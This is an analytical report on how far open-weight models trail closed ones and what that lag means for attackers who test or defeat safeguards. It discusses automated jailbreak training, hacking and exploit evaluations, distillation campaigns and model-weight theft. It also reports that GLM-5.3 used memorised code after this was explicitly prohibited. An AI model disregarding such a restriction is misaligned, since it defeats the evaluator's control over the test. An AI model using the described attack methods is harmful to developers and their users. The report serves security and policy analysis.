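Other results also point to general attacking skill rather than self-knowledge. Kritz and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor as attackers against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but o3, from a different company, did best. The *Claudini* algorithms worked on a model unrelated to those used to develop them. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* reports that trained attackers with only a billion parameters have broken much larger models, which they can hardly have done through self-knowledge.

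None of these experiments was designed to isolate self-knowledge, so it could still have a small effect. Developers could easily guard against this by including the target model among the attackers they test with. They can do so before release, when outsiders still can't.

### What the developer has left

A developer has a capability lead over users of released models only if it has tested its safeguards with a later internal model. Without that lead, it can still benefit from its privileged access to the target.

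*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, to attack two larger ones, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Such training often stalls because the target refuses everything at first, leaving the attacker with no reward to learn from. The researchers avoided this by starting with a modified copy of the target that rarely refused, then moving in steps towards the original. Only the developer of a closed model can make such copies of it.

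They tested the method on 12 difficult combinations of target and harmful request. It had the highest average success rate on all 12, with a best result of 61 per cent per attempt. Training against the unmodified target alone, which an outsider could attempt through a paid service, worked for only one combination. The researchers chose these requests because thousands of earlier attempts had failed, so the comparison shows the benefit of privileged access where it is greatest.

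The advantage was smaller when Burzyński and colleagues trained one attacker on eight requests and tested it on 39 others. Against gpt-oss-120b, training on the unmodified target gave a success rate of 56.4 per cent, and the method that used modified copies gave 54.3 per cent. Against Gemma 4 31B, the rates were 7.0 and 44.2 per cent. Access to the weights therefore seems to help most when a target or request is hard to break, which is where an outsider would struggle most.

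The developer also keeps its advantages in computing power and monitoring after release. An outsider who trains an attacking model against a closed model must send the provider a lot of suspicious traffic, which the provider can learn from. The developer can buy access to competitors' models, if their terms allow it, and test its safeguards against the same attacking models that outsiders would choose.

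## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Attackers who run an open-weight model privately avoid the monitoring and bans that come with a closed one, but they have to use capabilities that lag behind those of closed models. Published estimates of the lag range from three to ten months. Part of this range comes from differences between the models, and much of the rest comes from how researchers measure the lag.

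### Counting back from an open-weight model

Researchers measure the lag by taking the best open-weight model and counting how many months earlier closed models first reached the same level. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. If GLM-5.2 is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February, the lag on the day of release is 131 days, a little over four months.

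The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. If nobody had done so by 16 August, the best open-weight model would still have been at February's level, and the lag would have been more than six months. A study that uses only release days therefore measures the lag at its shortest, and gets a lower figure than a study that averages over every day for the same models.

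Either way, the calculation measures how long ago closed models reached the level open ones are at now, but not how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. Suppose closed models make a leap in April that open ones will need two years to repeat. If a new open-weight model in June matches the best closed model from February, the measured lag is still four months. The two-year wait enters the data only when it ends, so an average of completed catch-ups leaves out long ones that are still under way.

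### General capability

Epoch AI's estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch fits a statistical model to the scores of many AI systems on many benchmarks, and gives each system one number on an arbitrary scale. It combines benchmarks because a single one is too hard for most models at first and too easy several years later. The GPT-4 released in March 2023 scores about 126, and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

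In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by three months on average, or about 7 points. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeated the analysis for the first five months of 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. This is only weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one five months.

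Because index scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores. They counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This rule favours the open-weight model. If they had required it to have the higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months.

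Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the effect. It scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). Under the stricter rule, it had caught up with GPT-5 but not with Gemini 3 Pro. Judging by these three models alone, closed models had passed its level five months earlier. But the margin of error on each score is several points, so under the lenient rule Kimi K2.6 would probably count as level with Gemini 3 Pro too. The choice of rule alone would then shorten the lag by at least three weeks.

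The stricter rule also agrees better with the index itself. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points is worth

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months,

which is close to six and well above four. The four-month figure is useful for a cautious defender who wants to know which closed models an attacker's open-weight model might plausibly equal. As an estimate of the typical distance between the two groups, six months is better.

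The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built a similar index and gets longer lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI fits θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. It reports capability on a scale where every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so 120 points roughly double them. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Two months before that assessment, CAISI (2026) had put another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

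### Hacking

AISI's July 2026 study measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, using short tasks and long simulated attacks. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

AISI used 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare the results with older ones. Eighteen of the 70 are within reach of a technical person with little security experience. Another 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten, and eight call for an expert. The tasks cover skills such as cryptography, finding flaws in software and breaking into websites. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

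GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, a model five months older. When AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

The long test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking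 even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test.

AISI bases its overall estimate of four to seven months on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. It gives the long test less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. It is also hard to tell why a model stalls, since it may lack the skill for one step or may be unable to keep a long plan going. The networks have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so reaching step 11 in one is easier than in a well-guarded company's network.

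AISI's unpublished tests had found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. Hacking therefore seems to be one area where the lag has shrunk. But AISI completed the comparison just after two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. AISI doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

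Open-weight models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through providers other than their developers, so an attacker's costs could differ.

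Two other studies from 2026 give similar lags. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, which again puts it four months behind. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by the research firm Lyptus. Lyptus gave models 291 hacking tasks and estimated the longest tasks each model could complete at least half the time, measured by how long experts would take. Open models trailed by 5.7 months. The length of task that models can complete has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models.

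### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards. A joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best US models. The evaluation used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
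|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model could run its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76 per cent figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The joint evaluation does not express these differences in months, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench. The article suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned general skills from Claude's answers, which rarely include advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks it.

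GLM-5.3 followed in August and was much stronger. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A difference that small could easily be chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed.

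By these results, an open-weight model took about four months to repeat the jump that AISI had been unsure about. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for keeping such models under control, so an independent estimate is useful. Epoch AI provides one, using a hacking version of its index. This version draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits.

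*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Whether the two results agree depends on the date one counts back from. Counting from mid-October gives March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared, and the results agree. Counting from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, which would put the model closer to Opus 4.6. The results would then conflict, and the broader index would deserve more trust than a single benchmark.

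The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models eight months earlier, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

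### Why the estimates differ

The table gives the lag for every measurement from which it can be determined. Where a study names a matching closed model but doesn't give the lag in months, the lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

| Published | Measured by | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
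| 2026 | Lyptus | Length of hacking tasks | Best available | 5.7 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General capability | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General capability | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
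| July 2026 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | 32-step attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | Best available | About 7 months |
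| September 2026 | Fasano and colleagues | Building complete exploits | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag include five months, more than seven months and about eight months, so estimates would still differ even if everyone tested the same model. AISI found longer lags on long tasks than on short ones, so an attacker who needs a model to work unsupervised for hours is probably further behind than the lag on short tasks suggests.

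Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for public benchmarks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42 and 78. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private test CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The comparison is only suggestive, because GLM-5.2 may just be weak at rewriting programs.

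A developer's choice of benchmark can make the lag disappear. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it reported a score of 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Finding a known flaw is easier for a model that has memorised the code. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and found that memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined. GLM-5.3 also used memorised code after Irregular explicitly prohibited it. Closed models benefit from memorised code too, so removing its effect would lower scores on both sides and might not change the lag much.

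Some exams are too easy to reveal any lag. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9, although Opus 4.8 was well ahead on CAISI's hacking and programming tests. An index that includes many easy exams shows less of the difference between the best models.

Other problems make open-weight models look worse. Testers know the leading closed models well and may not get an unfamiliar one to perform as well as it can. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. AISI made no special effort to get better results from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

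Token limits could also affect the measured lag. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3-Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. A model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer will hit a limit sooner and look less capable, even if an attacker would have let it continue. AISI's short tasks seem unaffected because the matches stayed the same with a much higher limit, but the 32-step attack was tested at only one limit.

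Comparing models under equal limits also underrates cheap ones if the attacker's main constraint is money. The $85 that pays for one run of the simulated attack with Opus 4.6 would pay for about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a model has a small chance of success on each run, 71 attempts could help the attacker more than several months of model progress, but the extra runs would not help if the model always stalls at the same step.

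Public benchmarks favor open-weight models, which is probably the larger error in estimates of the general capability lag, so six to eight months is more believable than three or four. For hacking, where AISI wrote its own tests, a lag of four to seven months is a reasonable estimate. Attackers with time to tune their model are likely to be nearer the lower end.

### Which release counts

The lag also depends on whose access it is measured from. If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview in August, it did so five months after Anthropic's staff got the model, four months after approved organisations got it in April, and two months after the general public got a model of the same class in June.

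The end of the period can be uncertain too, because developers sometimes offer an open-weight model through their own service before they publish the weights. An attacker who wants to run the model privately has to wait for the weights. Moonshot planned a gap of up to 11 days for Kimi K3, and Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

None of the estimates includes the strongest closed models, because outsiders can't test a model that its developer has not released. Epoch AI lists this as a reason its figure may be too low. The omission doesn't affect comparisons between released models, but a developer's full lead also includes the time it holds a model before release.

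### What an attacker gains from having the weights

When an open-weight model runs without its developer's filters, monitoring and bans, the only safeguard left is its refusal training, which is uneven even before anyone alters the weights. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for hacking help that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to build exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks either. Requests to test another model's safeguards also look like ordinary security work, so GLM-5.2's refusal training probably wouldn't hinder someone using it to find jailbreaks.

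GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to stop even openly malicious users. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. They also altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals, and Kumari reports that the altered model could still do most of its normal work. CAISI therefore treats its jailbreak results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them.

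Because of these differences, the capability lag can overstate an attacker's disadvantage. CAISI and AISI switched off the filters around the closed models when measuring their hacking ability, so that refusals wouldn't hide it, but ordinary customers get the filters. Someone the developer hasn't approved has to choose between a strong closed model that may refuse or report them and an open-weight model, some months older, that will keep working. For openly harmful tasks, the older model could be more useful.

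Open weights also give an attacker a stable tool. A company can change a closed model at any time, and attacks that relied on the old version may stop working. AISI lists permanence as a benefit of open-weight models, because legitimate users can build on them without worrying that the provider will withdraw them. It also helps an attacker who has spent months training one to write jailbreaks. If the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw in the model's safeguards, it can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch.

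Running the largest models privately takes substantial hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes apiece. More compact formats would take less memory, but the model still wouldn't fit on a single home computer. Many attackers would have to rent the chips, and the rental company can at least see who is paying. An amateur is more likely to use a smaller model, or to use an open-weight model through someone else's service, where the host can add filters and ban users. Attackers who run the largest models without any outside oversight are therefore more likely to be criminal groups or states than curious individuals.

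Defenders use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics within a week.

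### Enough capability without parity

A six-month lag offers no protection against an attack that a six-month-old model can already carry out. In June 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had already made it pointless to debate limits on access to Mythos. That conclusion was early, because CAISI measured GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, well below Mythos Preview. But attackers can still do damage with a model weaker than Mythos Preview.

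On average, Kimi K3 got little more than halfway through the simulated company network, but it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems when directed to do so and given initial access. If its true success rate is 10 per cent and its runs are independent, seven runs would give it an even chance of at least one success. For an attacker who can afford seven runs, the difference between Kimi K3 and the best closed models is then a matter of cost. However, one success in ten runs is very weak evidence for the true rate, and a real company might notice the failed runs.

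The argument is much weaker for hard targets. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 could exploit any of the 41 Chrome flaws to run its own code, while the best US models did so for about half of them. More attempts may not help a model that makes no progress on the final step. The lag is therefore most valuable for tasks that the best closed models can do and open-weight models can't do at all, and it has little value for tasks that both can do. A single new release can move a task from the first group to the second, as GLM-5.3 did with the Chrome flaws within weeks of the Kimi K3 evaluation.

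In Google DeepMind's prompt-injection experiments, all the attacking models easily broke Kimi K3, but only Gemini 4 Argon had much success against Argon. A developer with weak safeguards gains almost nothing from the open-weight lag, because any recent model can defeat them. A developer with strong safeguards gains more, because attackers are still limited by how capable their models are.

The formula from Panfilov and colleagues depends on the gap between the attacker and the model under attack, so matching the target matters more here than matching the frontier. With a lag of six months, open-weight attackers match a closed model about six months after its release, however far the newest closed models have advanced by then.

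### The missing measurement

No one appears to have published an estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at defeating safeguards. In related work, CAISI built an automated system that searches for prompt injections suited to each model, but used it to test how well GLM-5.2 resists attacks, not how well it attacks other models. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than other open-weight models and worse than closed US ones.

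DeepMind's experiments used open-weight models as attackers, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 ranked between the Gemini Flash models and Argon itself in their success against Argon. Converting this result into a lag in months would require knowing which older closed model first attacked as well as Kimi K3 does. The experiments can't show this because they included no older models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

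The study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers would run every leading open-weight and closed model of the past two years against the same set of targets, with the same number of attempts and the same grader. They would then apply Epoch AI's matching rule to the success rates and report the result under both the lenient and the strict version of the rule. The targets would need to vary widely in resistance, because weak targets alone would make all the models look equally capable.

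Many closed models refuse to attack other models, which would complicate the comparison. A fair test of skill would need versions that don't refuse, and usually only the developers have those. A test of the public versions would be equally useful, but it would measure how much an ordinary attacker loses by choosing an open-weight model. The two lags could differ considerably. If the best closed models refuse most attack work, an open-weight model could be months behind them in skill and still be the best attacker available to the public.

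Until someone runs such a study, the hacking estimates are probably the nearest substitute, since hacking and prompt injection both involve probing a system, learning from failures and trying again. They are a rough substitute, because a model can be much better at hacking without being any better at prompt injection, as DeepMind found with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

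## What shortens and lengthens the lead

Followers shorten the lead by training on the outputs of the leaders' models, copying their methods and getting more from each chip. Theft of a leader's model could eliminate the lead immediately. Leaders lengthen it by buying more computing power and by waiting longer to release their models. Some of these causes change the number of months between leaders and followers without changing the gap in capability, and the capability gap matters more to a developer that attacks its own safeguards to test them.

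### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models that are cheaper to run. A competitor can also send a closed model millions of questions and train on the answers, though OpenAI's terms generally prohibit this. The competitor needs access to the model first, so distillation can shorten the open-weight lag but not the holding time.

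Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer. Others asked it to grade answers, and a follower can use those grades as a reward signal in its own reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

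By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a July operation that tricked its models into outputting reasoning that is normally hidden. OpenAI linked the core of the operation to people at Moonshot, which has denied building its models through distillation.

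Most of this evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused. It also measures how much data followers collected, not how much capability they gained from it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of the training method, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's effect. It also cites a comparison in which people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI calls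 the evidence patchy and doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

### What distillation copies well

Distillation seems to preserve skill at easier problems better than skill at hard ones. The table shows Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and three smaller models distilled from it. MATH and AIME are sets of competition mathematics problems, and AIME is the harder set. GPQA tests graduate-level science.

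| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model achieved 86 per cent of the score of its teacher, R1, on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME. Small models may do poorly on hard problems however they are trained, so distillation may not be the cause. But testing these models only on MATH would make them seem much closer to R1 than they are.

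Long tasks probably widen the gap between a student model and its teacher. The student learns from situations the teacher encountered. Partway through a long task, it may make a mistake the teacher would not have made and face a situation its training data never covered. Small differences in accuracy also compound. If the teacher gets 99 per cent of steps right and the student 98 per cent, they look almost equal on short questions, but over 50 steps with no chance to recover from a mistake, the teacher finishes 61 per cent of the time and the student 36 per cent. Epoch AI expects followers to need large-scale reinforcement learning as well, so that their models learn from their own trial and error.

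This would help explain why AISI found longer lags on its 32-step attack than on short tasks. It also fits the finding in *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Neither result separates the effect of distillation from other causes, though, since developers can tune a model to public benchmarks without distilling another model.

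Whether distillation transfers hacking skills is disputed. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's filters had kept Kimi K3 from learning them, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 then did far better. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic attributes this to Z.ai extracting hacking skills from leading American models.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, instead describes how Z.ai trained the model by reinforcement learning in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and its ability to exploit them rose further than the company had intended. Both accounts could be true, because a follower can use a stronger model to write tasks for this kind of training. But if most of the gain came from Z.ai's own training, better defences against distillation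 won't stop other followers from doing the same.

### Defences against distillation

Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. The measures focus on Claude's written reasoning, the most valuable training material. Classifiers block attempts to extract it, and Anthropic bans or limits persistent offenders and charges them for blocked requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests trigger the system.

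Even if defences cut the data that followers can collect by 99 per cent, the remainder may still be useful. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distil R1, and it assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange when estimating what MiniMax collected. At that length, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens, and 1 per cent of that is 15 billion, more than DeepSeek needed. The comparison is rough, because exchanges vary in length and Anthropic's percentage refers to reasoning in particular. But it suggests that followers could still copy a few skills, even if the defences limit how many.

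Followers can also switch to another developer's model when one becomes harder to distil. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report that both companies turned to OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its defences. The report relies on anonymous sources, and no public technical evidence confirms it. Followers may not need their own accounts, because they can buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop than direct attacks. No developer can therefore secure its lead alone, because followers can turn to whichever leading model is least guarded.

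### Copying methods

Followers can copy a leader's methods without using its outputs. Epoch AI points out that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Copying still takes time for experiments and a new training run, and Epoch AI uses about three months as an illustrative figure. Leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their work.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that the lead grows and shrinks in cycles. A closed developer makes an advance, pulls ahead, and loses much of the lead as others work out what it did. Open models needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The paper dates the current period from Claude Opus 4.5 and its skill at long coding tasks. In this period, open models needed 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2.

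Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period. Three periods are too few to establish such a trend, and the authors chose different benchmarks for each. Open models also started the reasoning period only 12 points behind, compared with 36 in the previous period, so they had less catching up to do. The cycle is more convincing than the halving. It implies that an average lag will understate the lead just after a breakthrough and overstate it just before the next.

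### Cheaper training and more chips

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that those who already had the most computing power can use the same savings to reach a higher level. An attacker can therefore gain a capability that used to be out of reach while the developer stays as far ahead as before.

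A simple model shows how this affects the lead. Effective computing power is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose that the leader has R times as much as the follower, and that both sides' effective computing power grows by a factor of g each year. The follower reaches the leader's current level after

ln R / ln g years.

| Leader's advantage (R) | Yearly growth (g) | Lag |
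|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9 times | 12.6 months |
| 3.3 times, after distillation | 9 times | 6.6 months |
| 10 times | 27 times | 8.4 months |

The growth rates are only illustrative. In the second row, distillation makes a follower's training three times as efficient, which could produce a lag of about six months even though the follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power. In the third row, training methods improve faster for everyone, so the lag is shorter than in the first row, but the leader still has ten times the effective computing power. Defenders therefore have less time but the same relative advantage.

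The tenfold disadvantage is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. It expects export controls and slow domestic chip production to keep Chinese companies from closing much of the gap with US developers in the next two or three years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that in November 2026 the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips.

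Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad or smuggle them, and some skills depend less on computing power. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open models will stay close behind in coding, where public code is plentiful and a program can check whether an answer works. Attacking safeguards is similar in that an attacker can often tell quickly whether an attempt succeeded, but there is much less public data on successful attacks against the newest models.

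Amateurs are further behind because the best open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. That finding is more than a year old, and Z.ai's recent models are far too large for such a card. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and its smaller Flash version has 320 billion, which would take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each. If the 2025 estimate still holds, someone with a gaming computer is about a year behind the best released models, roughly twice as far behind as a group that can rent a cluster.

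### Stolen weights

A thief who copies an internal model's weights skips both the holding time and the open-weight lag. How likely this is depends on who tries. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of internal models, puts the leading developers at about level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. That should be enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping most standard operations by the most capable state hackers should take level 4. If the essay is right, a criminal who wants a better attacking model will usually have to wait for a release, while a determined state may be able to steal one sooner.

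Anthropic had several lapses in spring 2026. It accidentally exposed information about Mythos Preview and the source code of its Claude Code application. In April, on the day Anthropic launched the restricted release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which may describe the same breach, reports that workers at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to access Anthropic's models. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

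None of these incidents involved stolen weights. Anthropic closed the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which would have been impossible if they had copied the model. But the breach shows that a few people can gain access to a developer's most capable model, and so erase its lead over them, without copying the weights. Those people could have used the model to prepare attacks on other products, and kept what they learned after their access ended.

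Model weights are large, which slows theft. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems. At one megabyte a second, for example, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to copy, giving the security team that long to notice. The essay counts this as progress towards level 4, although that level requires enforcement in hardware and Anthropic enforces the limit through its network. The limit would do little to stop someone from stealing a description of a new training method, which is a much smaller file, but the thief would then need computing power and months to train a model with it.

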